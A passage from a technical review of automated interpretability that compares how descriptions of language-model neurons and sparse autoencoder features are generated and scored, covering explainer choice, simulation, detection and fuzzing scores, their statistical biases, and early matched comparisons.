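Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions of SAE features with one model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and varied the source of the descriptions: the same Llama model, a smaller 8-billion-parameter one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a person. The table gives median scores. The human descriptions and all the simulation scores cover only 100 features.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
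|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| None (random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Replacing the 8B explainer with the 70B model raised the fuzzing score by 0.06 and the detection score by 0.04. Replacing the 70B model with Claude or a person changed either score by at most 0.01. In an earlier summary from 2024, EleutherAI found open models somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at writing and grading descriptions, so the difference between strong explainers was small but not always zero.

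Changing the prompt also had little effect. With chain of thought, the median score stayed at 0.76 on fuzzing and fell from 0.74 to 0.73 on detection. Leaving out the activation strengths, which the prompt listed after each excerpt, lowered both medians by 0.01. This suggests that the older format hurt the neuron descriptions because it interrupted the text with numbers, not because activation strengths are themselves confusing.

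The two teams made different kinds of changes, so their results don't show that descriptions of neurons depend heavily on the explainer while descriptions of features hardly do. Choi and colleagues generated more descriptions and selected among them, whereas Paulo and colleagues replaced one competent explainer with another and kept one description from each. Choi and colleagues also spent far more per description. They paid $15,951 for GPT-4o-mini to describe 917,504 neuron polarities, or about 1.7 cents each, while Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million features at $200, or 0.02 cents each. Prices vary between models, but most of this nearly 90-fold difference comes from how much more text Choi and colleagues' explainer processed for each unit.

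### An agent that tests its own descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne tried another way to get better descriptions of SAE features, in a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme. Delphi, the open-source library that runs EleutherAI's pipeline, normally shows the explainer a set of excerpts and keeps the description it returns. They first inspected Delphi's descriptions of 50 features from a Gemma 2 2B SAE and judged 19 of the descriptions faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input of features that are better explained by their effect on the output. Two were wrong, and three were hard to read.

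To avoid these faults, they then built an agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps. It could sample texts from any part of the activation range, write new texts to try to disprove its own hypothesis, and amplify a feature to see how the model's output changed. It could also score and revise its draft descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and graded the machine descriptions. Human experts, who could also test prompts and amplify features, described the same units. The table shows the mean scores for 27 features, in per cent.

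| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

The agent roughly matched the standard pipeline but did not beat it, and it cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. On some features it corrected a clear mistake. For instance, Delphi described one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responded to nouns related to television. On another feature, the agent reworded the description 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement without gathering new evidence. It rarely amplified features, because describing their effects on the output doesn't improve detection or fuzzing scores.

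The low human scores seem to contradict Paulo and colleagues, who found people and models about equal, but the instructions may explain the difference. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote to satisfy five quality criteria, including covering edge cases and stating effects on the output. One human description listed "so" or "thus" before "far" as well as "to" before "date", and scored 59% on detection. Delphi's description was just "so far" and scored 97.5%. Some of an explainer's apparent skill is therefore how well its descriptions suit the scorer.

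### A ceiling, or prompts tuned to one model?

If a person, Claude and Llama 70B all reach about 0.75 on fuzzing, perhaps the features can't be described any better. Parkhamchuk and Payne similarly report what they call weak evidence that the quality of the SAE limits the scores. The scores of Delphi and the agent correlated at 0.81 across features, so both methods tended to score low on the same features. The best achievable score was also higher for features whose activation was concentrated on one token. The best of the three descriptions averaged 91.6% where a single token accounted for at least half of a feature's total activation, compared with 76.7% where no token accounted for as much as a tenth.

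There are other explanations. Paulo and colleagues note that they hadn't optimised their prompts for Claude, which might have done better with prompts written for it. They also found that people scored 0.36 on simulation against 0.29 for Llama 70B, so scores on at least one measure could still improve. The scorer could also be the limit, since it may be unable to apply even an accurate description to a feature's weak activations.

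The strongest evidence against a fixed upper limit on scores comes from a simple script by Parkhamchuk and Payne. It tried several strategies on each feature and kept the highest-scoring description, which is effectively best-of-k sampling, and it beat both Delphi and the agent. The possible improvement over Delphi may be small, though. Weighted by the number of features in each group, the best of the three descriptions for each feature averages 85.5%, only 1.7 points above Delphi alone. This only weakly supports the idea that feature descriptions vary less in score than neuron descriptions do, because the human descriptions almost never won, so the choice was effectively between two. Neither team applied the whole Transluce method, with 25 or more samples and distillation, to SAE features.

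### Giving the explainer evidence about the output

An explainer can also do better if it receives different information. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) added evidence about how a unit affects the model's output. In one example, a feature activates on sentences about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the input and output evidence suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

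They obtained this evidence in two ways. The first method, VocabProj, converts a unit's direction v directly into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling step before the model's output, and W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method, TokenChange, amplifies the unit while the model reads 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Neither method requires searching a corpus for texts that activate the unit.

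Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the explainer throughout and tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge read the description and had to pick which of three sets of texts the model had produced with that unit amplified, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

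For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on the top exemplars alone passed the input test 56.6% of the time and the output test 49.2% of the time. Adding the TokenChange evidence raised these rates to 67.0% and 61.9%. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same addition raised the input rate only from 85.6% to 87.2%. In this experiment, the added evidence improved feature descriptions much more than neuron descriptions, although the models also differed.

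The higher pass rate for neurons doesn't mean they are easier to describe. A gated neuron has some activation on nearly every text, so even an unrelated description should pass about half the time. If the description of a sparse feature is wrong, the feature usually has zero activation on all ten sentences, which is a tie and counts as a failure.

The input test also checks the Transluce method without relying on simulation scores. Transluce's published descriptions, which were produced using selection and distillation, passed for 89.8% of the neurons. That is 4.2 points more than ordinary GPT-4o mini descriptions based on Transluce's exemplars, so at least part of the benefit carries over to another test. On the output test, the Transluce descriptions reached only 39%, not far above chance.

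Output evidence can also help with features that never activate on a sample of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used it to build test prompts for such features in Gemma 2 2B. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9.1% of the MLP features. Most of the successful prompts contained just a start marker and one token, so an activation doesn't confirm that the description was right.

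### Good units with bad descriptions

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish poor descriptions from units that have no clear meaning. One of their units responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described only as "belt". A model writing test sentences from that description will mostly produce sentences about clothing, which don't activate the unit.

FADE grades each description on four measures. Clarity is high when texts written from the description activate the unit more strongly than random texts do. If a is the activation on a text written from the description and n the activation on a random text,

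clarity = | 2 P(a > n) − 1 |

Clarity is 0 when neither kind of text tends to have the higher activation, and 1 when one kind always has the higher one. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts, after a model sorts them by whether they express the described concept. Purity is lower when natural texts without the concept also activate the unit strongly. Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model being studied write more about the concept.

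Puri and colleagues applied these measures to Transluce's descriptions of neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower purity. When Puri and colleagues generated their own descriptions with an ordinary prompted pipeline, clarity fell slightly, but responsiveness and purity rose significantly. They attribute this to Transluce's explainer having been trained on descriptions selected by simulation score.

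This fits what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. Their input test, like clarity, uses texts written from the description, and Transluce's descriptions do slightly better on both. The plainer descriptions do better on natural texts. Each team's descriptions did best on the kind of test that had shaped them. Puri and colleagues had an advantage because they had refined their prompts with FADE's help. They also took both their exemplars and their test texts from the Pile, while Transluce took its exemplars from web pages and chats.

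Puri and colleagues also conclude that SAE features are harder to describe well than MLP neurons. If so, a low average score for features may be partly due to explainers describing them badly.

### Explainers built for one kind of unit

Some recent explainers work only on SAE features. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, dispense with exemplars when describing a feature. They add the feature's direction to the internal vectors of a language model while it reads a fixed request for a description, and train the model's later layers to answer. For a token with vector h, the new vector is

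h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

Here v̂ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the vectors that receive it, and α (0.2 by default) sets the strength.

The training data was up to 48,000 features whose Neuronpedia descriptions had passed a quality filter. For other features, a judge decided whether the new description agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. The best version, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, produced descriptions that agreed for 52.3% of features that met the same standard as the training data. The same model reached 1.6% without the training, and training on 1,500 examples gave 36.4%.

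Explainer size mattered much more here than in Paulo and colleagues' test. With 12,000 examples and an early layer, agreement with Neuronpedia's descriptions was 19.6% for the 1B model, 32.9% for the 4B model and 48.1% for the 27B model. However, each model described features from its own SAE, so the units changed along with the explainer. Agreement with Neuronpedia is also not the same as accuracy. For one feature whose strongest token is always "forever", Neuronpedia's description is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the trained model's answer, "forever", is arguably better.

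Meng and colleagues describe two related systems. The first, SAEExplainer, also inserts a feature's representation into a language model, but trains the model through repeated rounds of preference optimisation, which teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones. The second, SAGE, is an agent that uses a feature's activations to propose, test and revise descriptions. *NeuronScope* also uses activation feedback to revise its description of each of a neuron's meanings, aiming to make it more precise.

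An explainer designed for features could be a poor choice for neurons, even if it can accept them. A neuron's output weights also give it a direction in the residual stream, so SAEVerbalizer could take that direction in place of a feature's. But SAEVerbalizer was trained only on SAE features that already had good descriptions, and with only one sign of each direction. Describing a gated neuron's negative polarity would require reversing its direction. When Meng and colleagues reversed the direction of a feature described as "lessons learned", the model answered "lesson plan", a related phrase. They had no reason to test whether such an answer would be correct for a neuron.

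The opposite problem could affect Transluce's distilled explainers. Choi and colleagues say their method applies to any kind of unit, including SAE features, but they trained the distilled models only on neurons, using descriptions that a neuron-trained simulator scored highly. A list of word fragments may describe a neuron very well, but an explainer that has learned to write such lists may do poorly on a feature that depends on context.

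Even an explainer with no special training may favor one kind of unit, because researchers choose its prompt by trying it on particular units. Paulo and colleagues compared prompts and sampling methods on a set of SAE features, then scored neurons with the same pipeline. As an invented example, suppose a general-purpose explainer's descriptions average 0.45 for neurons and 0.55 for features, and training the explainer on neurons raises these scores to 0.60 and 0.58. A researcher who used only the trained version would report that neurons lead by 0.02, although features led by 0.10 before the training.

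## How much the scoring method changes the score

Choi and colleagues used two simulators to score the same descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each neuron had one description from the distilled explainer and one from a human expert. One simulator was the 8-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned for the task. The other was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had no special training and received a prompt in OpenAI's 2023 format. The table shows the average simulation scores.

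| Simulator | Machine descriptions | Human descriptions | Machine lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

Changing the simulator changed the average scores by more than 0.2, several times as much as replacing the human with the machine did. If a study scored neurons with the fine-tuned simulator and features with the prompted one, neurons could therefore come out about 0.2 ahead only because the simulators differed.

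The machine's descriptions scored higher than the human's for 75 of the 100 neurons with the fine-tuned simulator and for 65 with the prompted one. The human was one of the researchers, chosen by Choi and colleagues from four experts for writing trial descriptions that scored consistently higher. This person saw the same exemplars as the machine, could check drafts against the simulator, and spent about 3.6 minutes per neuron. But the human wrote an average of three descriptions per neuron and the machine wrote 25, so some of the machine's lead may come from the extra attempts.

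The lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Training should make a simulator better at applying a good description, and the team didn't try to improve the prompt for the 70B model.

### What the fine-tuned simulator learned

The team trained its simulator because prompting a large model was too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. The simulator takes a description and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. In one training example, the description is about due dates and deadlines, and the text is "Submissions are due September 1st".

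The first round of training, on randomly chosen descriptions, used 2,109 neurons and 25 excerpts per polarity, or about 105,000 examples. The second, on the top-ranked descriptions, used another 2,000 neurons and five excerpts per polarity.

All of these examples came from neurons in one model. The simulator could learn how many tokens such a neuron usually fires on in its top excerpts, how quickly its activation fades around the peak, and which activation patterns go with the phrases GPT-4o-mini uses most often. This helps it predict new neurons from the same model but could make it worse at predicting SAE features, which are exactly zero on nearly every token. If the simulator has learned to predict a small activation on the words around each match, it will be right for many neurons but wrong for many features, so a feature could score lower than a neuron with an equally accurate description.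 Choi and colleagues reported results only for neurons, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Paulo and colleagues scored the same descriptions of SAE features with different models, none of which had special training. The median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 8B, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fuzzing and detection scores varied by at most 0.06 among these models, and neither score was higher with Claude than with Llama 70B.

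A prompted Llama 3.1 70B gave neurons a score of 0.38 in one study and features a score of 0.29 in the other. This difference doesn't show that neurons are easier to describe, because the neuron descriptions were the best of 25 and the studies used different test texts. Choi and colleagues tested each description on 20 top-activating excerpts and 5 random ones, while Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts from across the activation range and 100 that didn't activate the feature.

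### The highest score for an on-or-off prediction

Some of the effect of the test texts follows from the definition of the correlation. Suppose that a description states exactly where a unit fires but not how strongly, and that a simulator applies it perfectly. The simulator predicts z = 1 wherever the unit is active and z = 0 elsewhere. Let p be the share of test tokens on which the unit is active, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of its activation on those tokens. If a is the activation on any token,

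Cov(a, z) = pm − (pm)p = p(1 − p)m

Var(z) = p(1 − p)

Var(a) = p(m² + s²) − p²m² = p(s² + (1 − p)m²)

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

r = √( (1 − p)m² / (s² + (1 − p)m²) )

The table gives the result for several values of p and s.

| Spread of active values | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = m/2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
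| s = m | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| s = 2m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Two descriptions can both predict perfectly where their units fire and still score 0.71 and 0.58, only because the second unit is active on more of the test tokens. The share of active tokens makes little difference below about 10%, but the spread of the active values matters whatever the share. Without a threshold, a gated neuron is at a further disadvantage, because its many small activations add variation that an on-or-off prediction can't capture.

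Paulo and colleagues argue that because features are so sparse, an on-or-off prediction could capture most of their variance. This is true only if the standard deviation of a feature's active values, s, is smaller than their mean, m. The share of variance captured is r², which for a rarely active unit is close to m²/(m² + s²). That is 80% when s is half of m, 50% when they are equal, and 20% when s is twice m.

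### Test sets made of top excerpts

A test set of 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones changes both p and s. Suppose each excerpt has 65 tokens and two units never fire in the random excerpts. The first fires on two tokens in each top excerpt, which is 2.5% of the test tokens. The second responds to a whole topic and fires on 50 tokens in each top excerpt, or 62% of the test tokens. If s equals m for both, an on-or-off prediction scores 0.70 for the first unit and 0.53 for the second. On ordinary text, both might fire on less than 1% of tokens, and both would then score about 0.71.

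The spread can instead raise the score when the excerpts are chosen for their high activations. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of ordinary tokens, and its activation is 1 on half of those active tokens and 9 on the other half. Its on-or-off score is 0.78. If its only active values in the top excerpts are 9s, the score rises to 1. A unit whose active values are all similar gains nothing from this selection.

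Mixing top and random excerpts also makes it possible to score above zero without knowing which tokens activate the unit. OpenAI's 2023 test used five of each. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 8 of the 64 tokens in each top excerpt and 0 everywhere else. A rule that predicts 1 on every token of the top excerpts and 0 on every token of the random ones gets a correlation of 0.26. That is higher than the average of about 0.15 for real descriptions in 2023, although the rule only separates top excerpts from random ones.

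*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found a similar weakness in published data. In a post hoc analysis, a rule based only on the order of the sequences outperformed GPT-4's published simulator. Order could reveal which sequences are active if, for instance, a dataset lists all the top excerpts before the random ones. The paper recommends separately reporting how well a simulator predicts activations within each sequence, because knowing which sequences are active doesn't help with that.

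### Choosing and scoring on the same texts

With best-of-k sampling, the winning score tends to be too high, because part of the winning margin is luck with the test texts.

Suppose the true scores of a unit's descriptions have standard deviation σ, and the choice of test texts adds an independent error with standard deviation τ. If both are normally distributed, the best observed score among 25 descriptions is on average about 1.97√(σ² + τ²) above the mean. A fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of this gain is luck, and that part disappears on new texts. With σ = 0.10 and τ = 0.05, the apparent gain is 0.22, of which 0.04 is luck. With σ = 0.02 and the same τ, it is 0.11, of which 0.09 is luck. Selecting a description and reporting its score on the same texts is therefore most misleading when a unit's descriptions are about equally good.

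Choi and colleagues used fresh texts for the comparison with human descriptions. Elsewhere they reported scores from the same texts they had used to select the descriptions, because rescoring the best description of every neuron would have taken 116 hours of GPU time. In their check on 100 neurons, the two scores differed by 0.04 on average, and the scores on fresh texts were often slightly lower. Reusing the selection texts therefore probably inflates scores by no more than about 0.04. That is small compared with the effect of the simulator, but it is as large as the lead of machine descriptions over human ones with the prompted simulator.

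They drew the fresh texts for their check in the same way, mostly from the top of the activation range. The check therefore shows that the descriptions hold up on other top-activating excerpts, but not whether they hold up on ordinary text.

### What detection and fuzzing reward

Paulo and colleagues designed detection and fuzzing as alternatives to simulation that take less compute. In both, the scorer reads a description and five excerpts in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each excerpt. Detection uses unmarked excerpts, while fuzzing marks tokens in them and the scorer should answer 1 only if every marked token fits the description.

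A description can score well on detection by identifying the right kind of text, even if it is wrong about which tokens are active, and on fuzzing by identifying the right tokens, even if it leaves out the context they need. One Gemma 2 9B feature fires on "is needed" in "This is needed because" and on similar phrases. The explainer described it as verbs that link a subject to additional information. This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the marks drew attention to suitable verbs, but only 0.43 on detection, below chance, because such verbs appear in many texts.

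Simulation is harder than fuzzing because the scorer has to find the active tokens without marks. The description of another feature as web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer could easily tell marked web addresses from other marked text, but in simulation it couldn't tell which part of an address was active.

Across 800 descriptions, the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.73 between fuzzing and detection. The correlation between detection and simulation was only 0.44, so those two methods often rank the descriptions differently. In July 2024, EleutherAI had found no correlation between detection and fuzzing for GPT-2 features when the explainer was given randomly sampled exemplars.

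The way researchers build the wrong answers for fuzzing can also distort the score. In the 2024 version, each incorrectly marked excerpt had the same number of inactive tokens marked, equal to the average number of marks across all the examples. Correctly marked excerpts could have any number of marks, often on consecutive tokens. A scorer could therefore get some answers right from the number or arrangement of the marks. EleutherAI found that Llama 3 70B failed badly at recognising the incorrectly marked excerpts, so that scorer evidently made little use of such clues.

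In later data reported in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a rule that ignored the description and used only a clue in the test's construction beat the stored scores of language models on every fuzzing set examined. One scorer also gave higher scores on data that contained the clue. The paper doesn't show that the clue changes which features rank highest, so the main danger is comparing scores between pipelines. It recommends giving the wrong examples the same distribution of marks as the right ones, and reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

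Two studies can also use the same name for different tests. The subtitle of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in these scores to pipeline choices. The paper measures detection with the 10 highest-activating sequences and 10 random ones. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating text above a random non-activating one. Paulo and colleagues report the share of correct answers, using activating texts from every tenth of the activation range. A detection score of 0.75 in one study is therefore not equivalent to 0.75 in the other. The fuzzing tests also differ. In the 2026 version, the scorer sees sequences with some tokens masked and predicts whether each original token would activate the unit.

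### Agreement with human ratings

One way to choose between scoring methods is to compare how well they agree with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 feature descriptions against 700 texts in total, with at least five texts per feature. Ratings ran from 1, for a description unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that describes the activation of the tokens. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the average rating and each automatic score. One of these scores, surprisal, measures how much a description helps a language model predict the activating texts.

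| Scoring method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With only 81 descriptions, the 95% margin of error on the top three figures is roughly 0.12 to 0.15. The order of the top three scoring methods is therefore uncertain, but all three clearly track human ratings better than surprisal and embedding do.

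The human raters judged how well a description fits a given text, so a description that is too broad can get full marks on every text that activates the feature. Human ratings can also be noisy, and Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this often makes crowdsourced evaluations of neuron descriptions unreliable. Paulo and colleagues' raters also saw only features. For neurons, Choi and colleagues offer only indirect evidence. The human's descriptions tended to score well on the same neurons as the machine's.

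### Descriptions that are too broad

Simulation, detection and fuzzing can all give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Huang and colleagues show why with an imagined neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong. The error costs nothing unless a test text contains "2001", and OpenAI's test had only five random texts. If a fraction n of all texts contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

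1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

When n is one in 1,000, the chance of finding a counterexample is 0.5%, so the bad description gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time. Using 100 random texts, as Paulo and colleagues did for detection, raises that chance only to about 10%. They acknowledge this weakness. Random texts can rarely show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a particular context, because most don't contain the word.

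Huang and colleagues' stricter test checks descriptions directly for errors. GPT-3.5 lists 20 words or phrases that a description covers and writes a sentence containing each one. If the neuron doesn't fire on a sentence, the description was too broad. The researchers also search a large corpus for texts on which the neuron does fire, and GPT-3.5 judges whether the description covers the active words. If it doesn't, the description was too narrow. The generated sentences are used to measure precision, the share of predicted activations that occur, and the corpus texts are used to measure recall, the share of actual activations that the description predicts.

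F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 averaged 0.56 for the 300 high-scoring neurons the team tested. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real descriptions carry information about their neurons.

The test is harsh on neurons because it counts any activation above zero as firing, so a weak response to an unrelated word is as much of an error as a strong one. SAE features would probably do better under this rule because they are zero on most texts. The near-zero correlation between F1 and the simulation score is weaker evidence of disagreement between the two measures than it seems, because all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with F1.

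Vague wording is another problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in one about pizza and related food items. "Related food items" could mean all Italian food or only pizza ingredients, so a simulator and a writer of test sentences might interpret it differently.

Another remedy is to choose negative sentences from natural text that resemble the texts that activate the feature, as Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) do in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. A description such as "stop" would then be tested on sentences that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. The paper reports that existing descriptions tend to be too broad and that this test exposes biases in existing methods. Ma and colleagues also improved descriptions by breaking them into components and refining them step by step.

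EleutherAI tried a different source of counterexamples, texts that activate features with directions similar to that of the feature being tested. Both features can activate on the same text, which EleutherAI's method did not fully account for. The method would also be hard to apply equally to neurons, because a large SAE often splits one property among several similar features, which makes near misses easy to find, while a neuron may have no similar neurons. Choosing counterexamples by the similarity of the texts avoids this problem.

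### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, devised two sanity checks for scoring methods. Both start with a unit and correct labels that show which inputs contain the concept it responds to. The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. A method passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

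The tests covered 18 metrics on vision and language models. The table lists the metrics closest to the methods already discussed and gives the share of real units whose score fell under each.

| Metric | Example of use | Labels halved | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sample | none here | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, top and random texts | Choi and colleagues | 88% | 60% |
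| Balanced accuracy | EleutherAI | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* | 95% | 59% |
| F1 | Huang and colleagues | 94% | 100% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts. Paulo and colleagues used equal numbers of each, so their detection score is a balanced accuracy too.

Correlation passes when texts are sampled uniformly but fails when half of them come from the top of the activation range. Oversampling those texts makes correlation behave more like recall, which doesn't count a description's predictions for inactive texts. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why descriptions with high simulation scores had low F1 scores in Huang and colleagues' test.

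A second experiment tested how well each metric separates correct descriptions from incorrect ones, using neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Correlation scored highest, with 0.88 on a uniform sample, where 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.66 on top and random texts.

Scoring with texts written to match a description has the opposite bias. A model asked for examples of a concept never produces all of them, so the labels are incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests favour descriptions that are too narrow. This bias applies to Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, the clarity measure in FADE and the precision half of Huang and colleagues' test. The two biases could partly explain why Transluce's descriptions did better on sentences written for the test than on natural ones.

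Most of the failures come from rarity, which matters for a comparison between neurons and features. Suppose a unit activates on a share p of texts, and its description covers all of them plus an equal number of others. The description has a precision of 0.5 whatever p is. It wrongly accepts a share p/(1 − p) of the non-activating texts, so

balanced accuracy = 1 − p / (2(1 − p))

Detection with random negatives can favour features for being rare, just as a simulator trained on neurons can favour neurons. Suppose a description matches every text that activates a feature or neuron, plus an equal number of texts that don't. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating texts, is 0.995 for a feature that activates on 1% of texts but 0.67 for a neuron that activates on 40%, even though the two descriptions are equally imprecise.

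F1 doesn't have this problem, because it is 0.67 for both descriptions. But F1 and correlation have to reflect how often the unit activates in ordinary text, and a small uniform sample would contain hardly any activating texts for a rare feature. If a feature activates on 1% of texts, finding 100 activating texts takes a sample of about 10,000. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of simulation with Llama 70B at $3,600 for 100,000 features with 100 texts each. With 10,000 texts each, it would cost about $360,000.

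## Studies that put neurons and features through one pipeline

A matched comparison puts neurons and features through the same pipeline, so differences in explainer or scorer can't account for a gap in their average scores. The gap may still depend on what the researchers count as a neuron, which units they test, and how often those units fire. At least six studies from 2023 to 2025 made such comparisons using written descriptions, and features scored higher in nearly all of their tests.

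### What "neuron basis" meant in the first comparisons

The earliest of the six, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, is a blog post from summer 2023 about Pythia-70M, a small open model. The researchers used OpenAI's pipeline almost unchanged. They took one 64-token excerpt from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. GPT-4 described each unit from five of its top 20 excerpts, and GPT-3.5 predicted the unit's activations on five more top excerpts and five random ones. The researchers scored between 40 and 150 units of each kind.

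In the layer 1 MLP, the post uses "neuron basis" to mean the 2,048 neurons of the hidden layer. The residual stream at layer 2 has no neurons, so there the term refers to the coordinates of the stream's vector, which are not a privileged basis.

In the MLP, features scored higher than neurons. The dictionary had 2,048 entries, as many as there were neurons, so the lead did not depend on a larger dictionary. The researchers also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The first 30 or so scored well, but the rest did no better than neurons.

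Features had an advantage over neurons because of the learned offset b inside their ReLU. This offset is almost always negative, so a feature stays at zero until its input is strong enough, which removes weak and noisy activations. Neurons had no such threshold. When the researchers removed b, features still scored clearly higher than neurons on the mixture of top and random excerpts. When they gave neurons a negative offset of proportionate size, the neurons' scores rose slightly at most. The threshold therefore explains little of the features' lead on that test. It matters much more on random excerpts, where removing the offset made the features' descriptions almost useless.

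In the residual stream, the result depended on which excerpts the score included. Features did no better on average than the coordinates on top and random excerpts together, but they did better on either set alone. This is possible because a simulator can raise its score on a mixture just by telling top excerpts from random ones.

Some residual coordinates stay high throughout a text that consists largely of numbers. A description that mentions numbers and lists is enough to tell such texts from others, even if it can't predict which tokens within them have higher values. Suppose a coordinate averages 6 in top excerpts and 1 in random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each excerpt. A simulator that predicts 8 on every token of the top excerpts and 0 on all others gets a correlation of 0.93, without explaining any of the variation within an excerpt.

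Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied almost the same pipeline across the layers of Pythia-70M's residual stream, with 150 units of each kind. Their main baseline was again the coordinates of the residual stream, with negative values set to zero. Features scored far higher in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. In layer 4 they scored about the same as directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent activations, and in the final layer they scored hardly any better than the alternatives.

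Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, which could explain the decline. They add that later features may also be more complex, or easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the explainer never saw. Absolute scores were modest even where features did well. The first five features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, averaging 0.31.

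We learn little about neurons from these results because the baseline was weak. Cunningham and colleagues found residual coordinates no more interpretable than random directions, although the earlier post had found them more interpretable at layer 2. Their comparison with true neurons is in an appendix, where they trained dictionaries with one feature per neuron on each MLP layer. They call the outcome a mixed success. Many features scored higher than the neurons, but many others never fired. In some dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half were active enough to score. The pipeline skips any unit that varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 excerpts, so the average score for features leaves out those that were rarely or never active.

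Two checks tested the residual-stream result. The first used only random excerpts for scoring. All the scores fell, but features stayed ahead, most clearly in the early layers. Random excerpts put features at a disadvantage because features seldom fire strongly in a small random sample. The second check made PCA and ICA as sparse as the features by counting only the K strongest directions as active at once, where K was the average number of active features. This reduced the features' lead only slightly. The second check did not include neurons, so between it and the blog post's rougher test with an added offset, only the blog post's test applies to neurons directly.

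### Human ratings across the activation range

Bricken and colleagues, in work published in October 2023, came closest to comparing neurons and features from the same site. They trained their SAE on the activations of the same 512 neurons they compared its features with. Those neurons use ReLU, so they can be exactly zero and are never negative, which removes two of the complications of newer models. They left out 11% of the SAE's 4,096 features, made up of 168 that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million.

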